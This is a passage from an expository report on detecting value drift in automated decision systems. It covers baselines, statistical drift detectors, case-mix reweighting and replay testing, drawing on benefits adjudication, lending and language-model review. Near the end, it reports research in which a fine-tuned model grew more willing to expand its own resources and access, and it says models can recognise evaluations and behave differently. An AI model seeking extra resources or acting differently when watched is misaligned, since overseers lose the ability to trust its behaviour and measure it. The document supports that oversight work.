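The inspector general picked the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest, and concluded that 17 of the 24 "generally aligned" with their offices. This seems to mean only that the office's average was on the same side of the national average as the judge's rate. By that standard, a judge in Greensboro, North Carolina, who allowed 95 percent of claims was aligned with an office that averaged 61 percent.

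A peer baseline also assumes that the group as a whole is sound. The average allowance rate fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2010 to 57 percent in 2023. A peer monitor would not have detected this change in a judge whose rate fell with the average, while a judge who stayed at 67 percent would have gone from average to ten percentage points above it.

The 2010 average may have reflected pressure to close cases. The agency asked judges for 500 to 700 decisions a year and estimated that a fully favorable decision took about four hours to draft and an unfavorable one about eight. Seven judges told the inspector general that this pressure may have led colleagues to allow more claims. Workload pressure that affects every judge is part of the peer baseline, so comparing judges with one another won't reveal it.

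The inspector general concluded that a very high or low rate doesn't by itself indicate error. That seems right, but the evidence that these judges were "generally accurate" is weaker. For most of the 24 judges, the agency's Appeals Council, which checks judges' decisions, agreed with more than 70 percent of the decisions it reviewed, but for at least one judge it had reviewed only two. Another part of the agency had reviewed 12 of the 24 more closely and identified problems such as findings without enough evidence. The inspector general did not check whether those criticisms were correct.

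Variation between judges also narrowed from 2007 to 2015, according to a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as described in FedWeek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The GAO attributed this to training and stronger quality checks. But judges can converge on a wrong answer as well as a right one. If supervisors reward staff for staying near the average, the peer baseline may cause the agreement it was supposed to measure.

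An office that wants to compare its system with human decision-makers has the same problems and must also choose which humans to use. The SSA's judges vary so widely that almost any automated system would match one of them. In one SSA office, a judge who allowed 91 percent of claims worked alongside one who allowed 21 percent. Of the 27 employees the inspector general interviewed, 12 said that judges could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. An office making this comparison would do better to have several people decide the same sample of claims and count their disagreements as part of the baseline.

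It would also need to keep those people's judgments and the system from influencing each other. Koulish and Evans report that ICE rewrote its tool's scoring in December 2013 to accommodate disagreements between the tool and supervisors. Such an adjustment makes a system agree more with the humans, whether or not they are right.

Other offices' systems make a good baseline only if they are independent. If ten benefits offices buy the same software and the vendor changes how it treats gaps in employment, all ten systems will drift together and none will stand out.

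### A written policy

If the baseline is a written policy, such as a statute or a set of instructions to staff, a decision counts as normal when it follows the text. Comparing decisions with the text can expose an injustice that was there from the start, if the text forbids it, or a failure to follow a new law. The New York settlement was a baseline of this kind. The Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report* likewise describes the agency's reviews as a way to ensure that decisions conform to "statute, regulations, and binding policy."

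The weakness of this baseline is that a written policy leaves a lot open to interpretation. The Appeals Council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. Judges who allow about 90 percent of claims and judges who allow about 20 percent can both do well on this test. An automated system could therefore drift a long way without violating the policy.

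A policy doesn't usually imply an approval rate. A law may state who is entitled to a benefit, but not how many of those people will apply. To compare a month of decisions with the law, officials have to work out what it requires in particular cases, and they may disagree. A policy baseline therefore depends more openly on a human standard than the other baselines do, and using it is close to an ordinary audit.

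There may even be two conflicting policies. The *Stieberger* plaintiffs also challenged an instruction for the SSA's judges to disregard federal court decisions that conflicted with the agency's policies. A monitor would have flagged a judge who obeyed the instruction if its baseline was the courts' rulings, but not if its baseline was the agency's policies.

### Keeping, dating and resetting baselines

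Since every baseline misses something, the office should keep several. At a minimum, it needs a fixed period for slow drift, a recent window for sudden changes, and an outside comparison for faults that were there from the start. Comparing the results can help explain an alarm. If the system's decisions differ from those of its first year but not from last month's, the change was probably slow. If they differ from other offices' decisions but not from the system's own past ones, the other offices probably changed.

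Each baseline needs a date and a note of the software version and the law in force at the time. This matters most after a reform. Suppose the office raises its approval rate to 66 percent but keeps only the old 60 percent baseline. If the reform's effect later fades, approvals will fall back toward 60 percent and the alarms will stop, as if the system were returning to normal. With a second baseline, dated just after the reform, the same fall would trigger an alarm.

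The office should also write down why each baseline should count as normal. For example, it could record that reviewers checked a sample of the decisions and found them lawful, which is a reason others can examine and dispute. Recording only that the data begin at that point would explain why the baseline was convenient, but not why it should count as normal. Bennett's worry about constant upheaval is a good argument against reopening the question every month, so the office could review its reasons at fixed intervals and whenever the law changes.

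Finally, the office has to decide who may reset a baseline, because frequent resets turn a fixed baseline into a moving one. In the slow decline, the expected difference takes until month seven to pass 1.96 standard errors. A manager who reset the baseline every six months would keep the expected difference below that threshold indefinitely, while approvals continued to fall by 6 points a year. A manager might do this without bad intentions, because a reset is an easy way to stop annoying alarms.

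The SSA's experience shows that an agency may change a measure while people are disputing it. According to Casebriefsco's *Association Of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler*, the agency stopped using allowance rates to select judges for review just before the judges' association sued. Only someone outside the team that runs the system should therefore be able to reset the baseline, and each reset should leave a public record of who made it and why. The old baseline should also be kept in use alongside the new one, so that people can still compare current decisions with those of the first year.

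## Choosing the detector

Once the benefits office has a record and a baseline, it needs a detector. Dozens are available, and they differ mainly in which changes they detect soonest.

### Tests for categories and scores

The chi-square test suits decisions that fall into categories. The office counts the decisions in each category this month (O), works out how many there would have been at the baseline's rates (E), and adds up over the categories

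χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose the system still approves 60 percent of its 2,000 monthly claims, but rejects only 30 percent and refers the other 10 percent to a caseworker. These rates come from a long baseline, so the office can treat them as exact. One month the system rejects 570 claims instead of the expected 600 and refers 230 instead of 200. The rejections add 30²/600 = 1.5 to the total, and the referrals add 30²/200 = 4.5. The total of 6.0 is just above 5.99, which chance alone would exceed in 5 percent of months. The same 30 claims count three times as much in the smaller category, so the test is good at detecting changes in rare decisions. It ignores the order of the categories, so it is less suited to detecting a slight shift along a scale.

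If the system gives each claim a score, the office can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score x, the test finds the share of claims that scored below x in each period, and takes the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

With 2,000 claims in each period, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 4.3 percentage points in 5 percent of comparisons. Hinder and colleagues explain that this threshold does not depend on how the scores are distributed, provided there are enough of them. The test uses only the order of the values, so the result is the same whether the office records a wage or its square root.

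The test is most sensitive to changes near the middle of the distribution. Suppose the system starts giving the lowest possible score to 3 percent of claimants, whom it used to score like everyone else. This changes the shares by at most 3 percentage points, so the office would probably get no alarm, however much those people lost.

An office with many fields can test each one separately, using stricter thresholds to limit false alarms. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a software library of detectors, describes two drawbacks. If the fields are related, the stricter thresholds can make false alarms much rarer than intended, which makes the tests more likely to miss real drift. Separate tests can also miss a change in how the fields combine, such as the swap of approval rates between claimants with steady and irregular work records. A chi-square test would catch the swap only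 if someone thought to combine the two fields into categories such as "steady record, rejected."

### Tests for whole cases

The kernel two-sample test compares all the fields of a case at once, and it also works on embeddings. It needs a kernel, which is a formula k(a, b) for how alike two cases are. The test then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

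If nothing has changed, this month's claims resemble last month's as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. A computer repeatedly shuffles the claims between the two months and recalculates the result to see how large it could be by chance. The office raises an alarm if the real result is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

Suppose two claims count as alike (k = 1) if they have the same type of work record and the same decision, and different (k = 0) otherwise. Two claims from before the swap are alike 27 percent of the time, and so are two from after it. A claim from before and one from after are alike only 25 percent of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.27 + 0.27 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.04. If the kernel compared only the decisions, all three rates would be 52 percent and MMD² would be zero.

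The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. The value of the most common kernel, the Gaussian, falls along a bell curve as the distance between two cases grows. It detects broad shifts better than differences much finer than the width of the bell. Seldon describes detectors that train the kernel on part of the data to maximize the test's power.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old decisions from new ones. The office labels the claims from each period, trains a model on half of them to guess the label, and tries it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the model will be right about half the time. With n test claims, equally many from each period, and an accuracy of A, the result in standard errors is

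z = (A − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

After the swap, the best possible model would guess "new" for rejected claimants with steady records and approved claimants with irregular ones, and it would be right 60 percent of the time. With 2,000 test claims, that is nearly nine standard errors above the 50 percent expected by chance.

A classifier best detects the changes that its type of model learns easily. Hinder and colleagues describe a detector called D3 that uses logistic regression by default. This model gives each field a weight and adds up the results. If the office supplied work record and decision as separate fields, the model would miss the swap because neither field has changed on its own. A model that can combine fields would find it. Some classifiers can also show which fields they relied on, which gives the office a place to start investigating after an alarm.

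### A running total

The tests above compare two batches of decisions. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead, so that small deviations in the same direction add up. After each new measurement, the office calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the distance of the latest figure from the baseline, in standard errors, and k is a fixed allowance that keeps chance fluctuations from accumulating. (This k is unrelated to the kernel.) The office raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h.

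In the slow decline described earlier, the approval rate falls by half a point a month. With a long baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 4, the total would grow as follows if there were no random variation.

| Month | Approval rate | Shortfall in standard errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 59.0% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 58.5% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 58.0% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 57.5% | 2.3 | 4.4 |

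The alarm comes in month five. Checking each month separately against a long baseline, with a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, would take about as long, but it would cause a false alarm about once every 20 months. A pair of CUSUM charts with these settings, one for falls and one for rises, causes one about every 168 months.

CUSUM is therefore best at detecting small, lasting changes in a single number. The office has to choose that number, and if it chooses the approval rate, it is again monitoring a named metric. It can avoid this by tracking a summary of the whole case, such as the distance between a claim's embedding and those of earlier claims.

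*SHIFT-JEV* tested three of these detectors on the same streams of decisions by language models. Each stream had 200 ordinary cases, followed by 200 after a change. The table shows the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, for the smaller of two models and when the change affected every later case.

| What changed | CUSUM on embedding distance | Kolmogorov–Smirnov on estimated risk of error | Chi-square on decisions |
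|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Requests that no option covered | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| How often each answer was correct | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| The list of options | 1% | 31% | 70% |

The chi-square test did best overall, but it also had the most suitable data. When the mix of correct answers changed, each case still looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before, so the change could be detected only from the decisions, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and CUSUM did not receive. The chi-square test also raised false alarms in 6 percent of unchanged streams with the smaller model and 10 percent with the larger one, against a target of 5 percent.

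### Janssen's theorem

No test can detect every kind of change equally well. Janssen proved this in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (2000) for tests that compare data with a fixed baseline distribution.

The proof treats each way a distribution could change as a direction in an infinite-dimensional space. For example, scores rise in one direction, they spread out in another, and the link between age and approval gets stronger in a third. The size of a change is the number of standard errors by which it would move the test statistic best suited to detecting it.

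Janssen showed that, for any limit on the size of the changes, a test with a false-alarm rate of α has power close to α except against changes in a finite-dimensional subspace, meaning those built from a limited number of directions. The test flags changes at right angles to all of these directions hardly more often than it raises false alarms. Whoever chooses the test therefore decides in advance which kinds of change it will detect well, whether or not they realize it.

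The theorem rests on a lemma that works like a budget. For each of a set of directions at right angles to one another, take the largest difference between the test's power and α for changes of up to K standard errors. The squares of these differences add up to no more than

α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and changes of up to two standard errors, the budget is about 2.5. A two-sided test designed for a single direction detects a change of two standard errors in that direction about 52 percent of the time, which is 47 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. No test can reach that detection rate in more than 11 such directions. A test with its power spread evenly over 1,000 directions would detect a change of this size at most 10 percent of the time. The power lost by recording many attributes is an example of this limit.

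Janssen doesn't consider the result surprising, since nobody can distinguish infinitely many possibilities with a finite number of observations. But it is easy to overlook because people often trust general-purpose tests to detect any change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, is roughly speaking much more sensitive to shifts in the median than to other changes.

The theorem applies only to changes of limited size, measured in standard errors, and any fixed change gets larger on that scale as data accumulate. A change of half a standard error with one month of claims on each side becomes three standard errors with 36 months on each side. General-purpose tests are typically consistent, which means their power against any fixed change approaches 100 percent as the sample grows. So the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can eventually detect a change at the edge of the distribution of scores, but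 by then the system may have been treating claimants with those scores differently for years.

The choice of test affects which claimants the monitor protects soonest, though the theorem doesn't show that the choice is a moral one. Someone can pick the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test without thinking that medians matter more than extremes. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which directions their tests favor and to choose a test that reflects the priorities of the experiment. To follow this advice, the office has to decide which changes it most wants to find, a decision that metric-free monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

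### Betting on what has changed

In practice, choosing a detector involves a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with a monitor that learns the direction of change while it runs.

If the office searches a month of claims for the largest change and then tests for it on the same claims, the change it finds may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by fixing what the monitor will test for before each new case arrives.

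Before each case, a program called the bettor examines the cases that have arrived so far and guesses what has changed. It expresses the guess as a witness function f, which gives high scores to cases that would be more common after the suspected change. When the next case, X_t, arrives, the bettor's return is

r_t = f_t(X_t) − (1/m) Σ f_t(Z_i).

The cases Z_1 to Z_m are the calibration set, a sample from before any change. The return is positive if the new case scores higher than the average calibration case. The bettor's wealth, M, starts at zero and changes with each case:

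M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λ r_t).

The number λ controls how much the bettor risks. The 1 added to the old wealth is a new dollar that the bettor stakes on each case. The change could begin at any time, and by then the bettor may have lost everything it staked earlier, so it needs new money.

The monitor raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is exact, returns average zero whatever the bettor guesses. After 300 cases the bettor has put in 300 dollars, so its expected wealth is at most 300 dollars. If the alarm threshold is 300 dollars, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 300 cases. Here α is 1/300, not the 5 percent false-alarm rate of a single test.

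Suppose the bettor has correctly guessed the swap at the benefits office. The bettor's witness gives a score of 1 to rejected claimants with steady records and approved claimants with irregular ones, and 0 to everyone else. Before the swap, 40 percent of claims score 1, and afterward 60 percent do. Zhou and colleagues set λ at 0.5, so each claim that scores 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and every other claim multiplies it by 0.8. Before the swap, the average multiplier is 1. Afterward, the wealth typically doubles about every ten claims, and $1 grows to $300 after about 84 claims, less than two days' work for the office.

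The researchers prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes that cases are independent and that the bettor never uses the calibration set to choose its witness. They still used a calibration set of only 30 cases, relying on simulations with 2,000 unchanged streams for each setting. The average run length met its target in every setting except a calibration set of 10 cases with a target of 10,000.

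An average over many streams can hide an unlucky calibration set in a single office, which has only one. In the swap example, the true share of claims that score 1 is 40 percent, but there is about a one in six chance that the share among the 30 calibration claims will be 30 percent or less. A bettor that kept using the same witness would then gain 5 percent or more per claim on average, even if nothing had changed. The bettors that Zhou and colleagues designed keep revising their witnesses, so this error is less likely to build up. A set of 30 makes most sense for a hospital that has just installed a system and has few past cases, while the benefits office has thousands and should use more of them.

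### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested several bettors, each of which estimates when the change began and trains a classifier to separate the cases before that point from those after it. One bettor used embeddings, and another used 32 features that a second neural network extracted from them. A third used concepts. To produce these, a small OpenAI language model listed key phrases for each case, software sorted the phrases into topics, and the model wrote yes/no questions based on the topics whose frequency had changed most. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the embedding and concept bettors, and this averaging preserves the guarantee about false alarms.

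The researchers compared these with fixed monitors. One measured how far each case was from the average past case. Another followed a direction in the embeddings defined by a written description of the true change, and a third followed an unrelated direction. A fourth, the "oracle," used the actual difference between the embeddings before and after the change, to show how quickly a fixed monitor could detect the change with perfect information.

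| Data | What changed | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Concepts, then the ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | The ensemble, then concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | The ensemble, then concepts |
| Clinical notes | The vendor updated the drafting software | The ensemble and embeddings |

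With the restaurant reviews, the concept bettor soon arrived at questions about ambiance or atmosphere and detected the change only slightly later than the oracle. The fixed monitor was slow to detect it, even though it used a description of the true change. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard to write a text whose embedding points in the right direction. So an office could predict exactly what will change and still build a poor monitor for it.

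The fixed monitor with the right description did better on yellow bills, where it was among the next fastest after the ensemble and the concept bettor. For white crowns, the adaptive monitors all took about the same time and were much faster than the fixed ones. The concept bettor sometimes tested for a dark head, the opposite of the true change but just as useful for detecting it.

The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The department used an AI scribe, which drafts notes for clinicians to correct. The vendor updated the scribe on February 25, 2026, without disclosing the changes. The researchers monitored the clinicians' edits to one section of the notes, using 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the adaptive monitors were substantially faster than the fixed ones. The concept bettor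 was slower than the embedding bettor, probably because the update changed the drafts' whole structure and made them more concise.

The concept bettor explained the change better. In one stream, the share of notes from which clinicians had removed unnecessary, redundant or irrelevant content fell from 91 to 68 percent. That drop matched what many of the rheumatologists had said about the update. The hospital's AI operations team also found the concept bettor easier to act on.

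These results are good evidence that adaptive monitors can find sudden changes that nobody specified in advance. They are weaker evidence about slow value drift, because none of the streams changed gradually over a year. The changes in the reviews and photographs were large and artificial, and the researchers already knew the date of the software update.

### What adaptivity gains

Betting makes it much easier to test many witnesses at once when a change is large or lasts a long time. Suppose the office averages the wealth of 1,000 bettors, each with a different fixed witness, and only one of them has guessed the swap. For the average to reach 300 dollars, that bettor needs 300,000. Its wealth doubles about every ten claims, so it gets there after about 185 claims, compared with 84 if it were the only bettor. That is still less than a tenth of a month's claims.

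This does not remove Janssen's limit, because a rule that raises an alarm within a certain number of cases is still a test, and Janssen notes that even adaptive tests have limited total power to distribute. Adaptivity helps when monitoring continues, because if a change lasts, the bettor can use some cases to learn what it is and later ones to confirm it.

Small changes remain difficult to detect. With λ at 0.5, the bettor in the swap example typically makes money only if the share of claims that score 1 rises from 40 percent to more than 46 percent. If it rises to 42 percent, the wealth typically shrinks, and an alarm depends on a lucky streak. A λ of about 0.08 would suit that change but respond more slowly to large ones. λ therefore tunes the detector to changes of a certain size, much as k does in a CUSUM chart. Zhou and colleagues kept λ constant and left adjusting it during monitoring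 to later work.

The bettor also can detect only changes that its record and classifier can represent. The concept bettor in these experiments used logistic regression. If its questions were "Does the claimant have a steady work record?" and "Did the system approve the claim?", it would miss the swap, because the share of yes answers to each question stays the same. It would need a question that combined the two, which the language model might never propose because it works from topics that have individually become more or less common.

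Another difficulty with using a language model in the monitor is that, as Zhou and colleagues warn, a provider may replace the model without telling anyone. If the new version answers the same questions differently, the office may get an alarm caused by the change in its own monitor.

People also set a standard when they write the language model's instructions. According to Zhou and colleagues, one advantage of concepts is that a team can limit alarms to changes of practical interest, such as changes in the quality of clinical notes, and ignore changes in writing style. The team can state its priorities in the prompt that asks for key phrases. For the restaurant reviews, the prompt included an instruction to concentrate on what was relevant to dining.

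Specifying which kinds of change don't matter is a weaker commitment than naming a metric, because the team doesn't have to predict what will change. But it can be just as contentious. Suppose the benefits office sets its monitor to ignore style, and the system starts mentioning the right to appeal in the last line of its rejection letters instead of the first. An official might call this a matter of style, but it could lead fewer people to appeal.

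The office can reduce this risk by running an embedding bettor without such instructions alongside the concept bettor and averaging their wealth, as the ensemble does. Either bettor would then have to reach 600 dollars instead of 300 to raise an alarm on its own. After a change as large as the swap, reaching the higher amount takes about ten more claims.

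## Separating a changed decision rule from changed cases

The benefits office wants an alarm when its system's decision rule changes. But the applicants also change, and a new mix of cases can trigger an alarm when the rule hasn't changed or prevent one when it has.

Suppose the harvest ends, and the next month 600 people with steady work records and 1,400 with irregular ones apply, instead of 1,000 of each. The system still approves 70 percent of steady claimants and 50 percent of irregular ones, so it approves 420 + 700 = 1,120 claims, or 56 percent. That is 4 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, below the usual 60 percent. A monitor that compares each month's overall rate with the previous month's would raise an alarm, although there has been no value drift.

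In another month the mix shifts the other way, to 1,400 steady claimants and 600 irregular ones. Under the old rule the system would approve 980 of the steady claimants and 300 of the irregular ones, for a total of 1,280, or 64 percent. But the system has become stricter and now refuses one in sixteen of the claimants it would have approved. That removes 80 approvals and leaves 1,200, so the approval rate stays at 60 percent even though the rule has changed.

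| Month | Steady claimants | Irregular claimants | Steady approved | Irregular approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| After the harvest | 600 | 1,400 | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| Stricter rule | 1,400 | 600 | 65.6% | 46.9% | 60% |

A detector that compares whole cases, such as the kernel two-sample test, would probably raise an alarm in both months, because the share of irregular work records has changed by 20 percentage points. It would not show that the decision rule changed in only one of those months.

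The change in the share of decision D is the sum of two parts:

P_new(D) − P_old(D) = Σ [P_new(X) − P_old(X)] × P_old(D given X) + Σ P_new(X) × [P_new(D given X) − P_old(D given X)].

The first sum is the effect of the case mix and the second is the effect of the rule. After the harvest, the two effects are −4 points and zero, respectively. In the stricter month, they are +4 and −4 points, so they cancel out.

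Changes in case mix can keep a monitor in alarm for years. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple credit-scoring model on 2008 loans from a public Lending Club dataset, then applied it to loans from 2009 to 2018. Four monitors compared each year with 2008, using the borrowers' characteristics, the model's scores and two measures of its confidence. From 2012 on, all four exceeded their alarm thresholds every year. The model's rule stayed the same because nobody retrained it, so the alarms came entirely from changes in the loans.

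### Reweighting to the old case mix

Reweighting estimates what the approval rate would have been if this month's claims had come in the usual mix. The office gives each claim the weight

w(X) = P_old(X) / P_new(X)

and calculates the weighted share of approvals. Kinds of claim that have become more common therefore count for less. In the stricter month, each steady claim counts as 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 of a claim and each irregular one as 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. The reweighted approval rate is 56.25 percent, so the drift is visible again. After the harvest, the reweighted rate is 60 percent and the false alarm disappears.

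The correction makes the estimate a little noisier. The 3.75-point fall in the stricter month is about 2.3 standard errors when the office compares that month with a single earlier one, so the chance of an alarm is about two in three. The same fall is about 3.2 standard errors when the office compares the month with a long baseline.

If the record has many fields, the office can get the weights from a classifier trained to tell new claims from old ones. The classifier must receive only the facts of each case, not the decision. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of old and new claims and gives a claim an 80 percent chance of being new. Claims like that have become about four times as common, so each gets a weight of one quarter.

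Reweighting only works if every kind of case in the baseline still appears. If 20 of the month's 2,000 claimants had irregular records, each would need a weight of 50, and the whole month would be about as informative as 79 equally weighted claims. If none did, the office could not tell how its system now treats such people.

The method also assumes that the decision rule doesn't affect the case mix. If people learn that the system has become harsh on job gaps, those with irregular records may stop applying. Reweighting would correct for their absence even though the rule caused it, so the office should also chart the case mix separately.

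Opposite changes in different groups can still cancel out in a reweighted total. If the system swapped its approval rates for steady and irregular claimants, as in the earlier example, the reweighted rate would stay at 60 percent.

### Testing the decision given the case

To find the swap, the office has to compare old and new approval rates within each kind of case. In the stricter month, the rate is 4.4 percentage points (2.3 standard errors) lower than in the usual month for steady claimants and 3.1 points (1.2 standard errors) lower for irregular claimants.

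If the office expects the rule to become stricter or more lenient toward everyone, it can average the two differences, giving more weight to the more precise one. This average is 2.6 standard errors below zero. The office can instead use a joint chi-square test, where the sum of squares is about 6.8, just above the 5 percent threshold of 5.99. After the swap, the average would be zero because a 20-point fall would cancel a 20-point rise, but the sum of squares would be about 167.

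With more fields, there are soon too few claims of each kind to compare. The office then needs to fit a model that predicts the system's decisions from the facts of each claim, using data from the baseline period. It can test whether this month's decisions differ from the predictions. This works only if the model describes the old rule well for the cases arriving now. Suppose the system has always refused people who earned more than $900 in their last month, but in the model, the chance of approval declines steadily as wages rise. If a wage increase moves many claimants past $900, the model will predict too many approvals, and the office will get an alarm even though the rule hasn't changed.

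A classifier that tells new decisions from old ones can also serve as a conditional test. The office trains one classifier on the facts alone and another on the facts and the decision, then checks whether the decision improves the predictions. It should compare the predicted probabilities, because counting correct guesses can miss a changed rule. In the stricter month, the best possible classifier is right 60 percent of the time with or without the decision, because steady records have become so much more common that the best guess is always "new" for a steady claim and "old" for an irregular one. But the decision still affects the probability that a claim is new, which for a steady claim is 62 percent if the system refused it and 57 percent if the system approved it.

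### Facts missing from the record

Reweighting and conditional tests both assume that the record includes the facts the rule uses. Suppose the system approves 60 percent of irregular claimants whose longest job gap was under a year and 40 percent of those with longer gaps, but the office records only that a claimant is irregular, not the length of the gaps. Normally half of irregular claimants have long gaps, and the group's approval rate is 50 percent. In a recession the share with long gaps rises to three quarters, and the approval rate falls to 45 percent. With 1,000 irregular claimants a month, the drop is 2.2 standard errors, and both methods would show it as a change in the rule. They can also miss a real change in the rule, because the group's approval rate may not move if the system becomes harsher on long gaps just as they become rarer.

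ICE's defense in New York was that its cases had changed because it was arresting different people. Comparing only people rated low risk addresses this defense to the extent that the rating covered the relevant facts and kept the same meaning over time. ICE's changes to the scoring make that doubtful.

ICE's officers met the people they were deciding about, so the records available to a court could omit facts the officers used. An office with an automated system can store everything the system received about each claim. The record then includes every fact the rule uses, unless the system also looks things up elsewhere or responds to something outside the file, such as how much of the year's budget remains. But a complete record may include a letter from the claimant, and no two letters are the same. To find comparable cases, the office has to summarize the letters in fields or embeddings,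 and the summary may leave out a fact the rule uses.

### Decisions and true outcomes

Papers on drift detection often warn that some changes are undetectable without labels, which are known values of the quantity a model tries to predict. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) call this quantity Y and the model's inputs X, and divide drift into changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y given X). They explain that without labels, one can detect a change in P(X), whether or not P(Y given X) also changes, but not a change in P(Y given X) alone.

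A monitor can detect a changed decision rule without knowing which decisions were right, because the rule is P(D given X), which doesn't involve Y. In lending, D is whether the lender approved the loan, which it knows the same day. Y is whether the borrower eventually defaults, which the lender may not learn for years. The lender records both D and X, so it can test for a change in the rule without waiting for outcomes.

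However, the monitors cannot detect a change in outcomes alone. Solozobov demonstrated this by altering only the outcomes in the Lending Club data, switching defaults and repayments for 3 percent of the 2009 loans and for up to 25 percent in later years. All four monitors gave exactly the same readings as before. This was inevitable because the monitors never received the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check that no outcome data had leaked into them. The scoring model was fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a monitor can detect a changed rule.

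The benefits office could not detect, from its cases and decisions alone, a change in the world that makes its rule wrong. Suppose employers start rehiring people with job gaps within weeks, so a gap no longer indicates need. If the system continues to treat gaps as it always has, and the same kinds of people apply, P(X) and P(D given X) both stay the same while more of the decisions become mistakes. Only information about outcomes, such as a follow-up of how claimants fared, could reveal this. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with true outcomes to catch such changes. Without outcome information, a monitor can also detect a new rule but cannot show whether its decisions are better.

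### Replaying fixed cases

In a replay, the office gives the same stored cases to the system at different times or to different versions of it. The case mix and the facts in the files stay the same, including facts that aren't recorded in a separate field. The office therefore doesn't need weights or a model of the old rule.

Replay also needs fewer cases, because it compares each case with itself. Suppose the office stores 400 claims, of which the system used to approve 240. If it now refuses one in sixteen of those, 15 approvals become refusals. If the system always gave the same answer to the same file, one changed decision would show that something had changed. But many systems built on language models vary from run to run. Suppose re-running the unchanged system turns four approvals into refusals and four refusals into approvals. After the drift, the office would see about 19 changes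 to refusal and 4 to approval. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is √(19 + 4), or about 4.8, so the excess of 15 is about 3.1 standard errors. Comparing a month of 2,000 live claims with the month before gave only 2.3 standard errors.

Replay assumes that stored cases go through the same system as live ones, with the same instructions and settings. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They measured nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, from GPT-4o through OpenAI's API as through the chat website. OpenAI's documentation presents the API version as a way to evaluate the chat model's behavior.

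A single setting can hide drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) induced drift in a small open model by training it on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it whether it would take chances to expand its own resources and access. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its share of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it was about 30 points lower. An office that replayed cases with reasoning on but switched it off for live claims to save money could miss nearly all of such drift.

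Replay also covers only the automated part of a decision. Replaying old cases through ICE's tool, for example, would have shown no change in the months when supervisors were already overriding it more often.

Stored cases become dated as new kinds of claim appear. The office can add recent claims and run them through both the current and old versions of the system, but only while it still has access to the old one. It also has to keep the stored cases private, or a supplier might adjust its system to them. A system might also recognize a test and behave differently. Kaplan cites several studies in which language models could often tell when someone was evaluating them, and warns that this behavior can invalidate any measurement of this kind. In his own experiments, he found as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but he could not rule out the problem.

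### The same papers under successive versions of a model

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) used replay to measure how much a decision rule can change when a company updates its model. Guo had twenty language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference. The conference had not yet decided on the papers, so no model could have learned the decisions in training.

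The main sample had 24 papers, eight each with low, middling and high ratings from human reviewers. Each model received each paper's text without the authors' names and filled in the conference's review form, which asks for a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as favoring acceptance.

| Reviewer | Released in 2026 | Share of papers on the accept side |
|---|---|---|
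| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
| Human reviewers | – | 31% |

The 82 percent is 18 of 22 papers, after exclusions. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, 15 of those 22 moved from the accept side to the reject side, and none moved the other way. Opus 4.6 was far more lenient than the human reviewers, and Opus 5.5 was stricter than they were.

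Google's models changed about as much, with the accept share falling from 79 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The share for OpenAI's models stayed between 0 and 29 percent in every generation. Guo compared consecutive generations in the three companies' product lines and found that the accept share fell by 25 to 71 points in six of the eleven comparisons and moved by no more than 12 in the other five. So an update doesn't always bring a large change, and the office would have to run the replay to find out whether a given update did.

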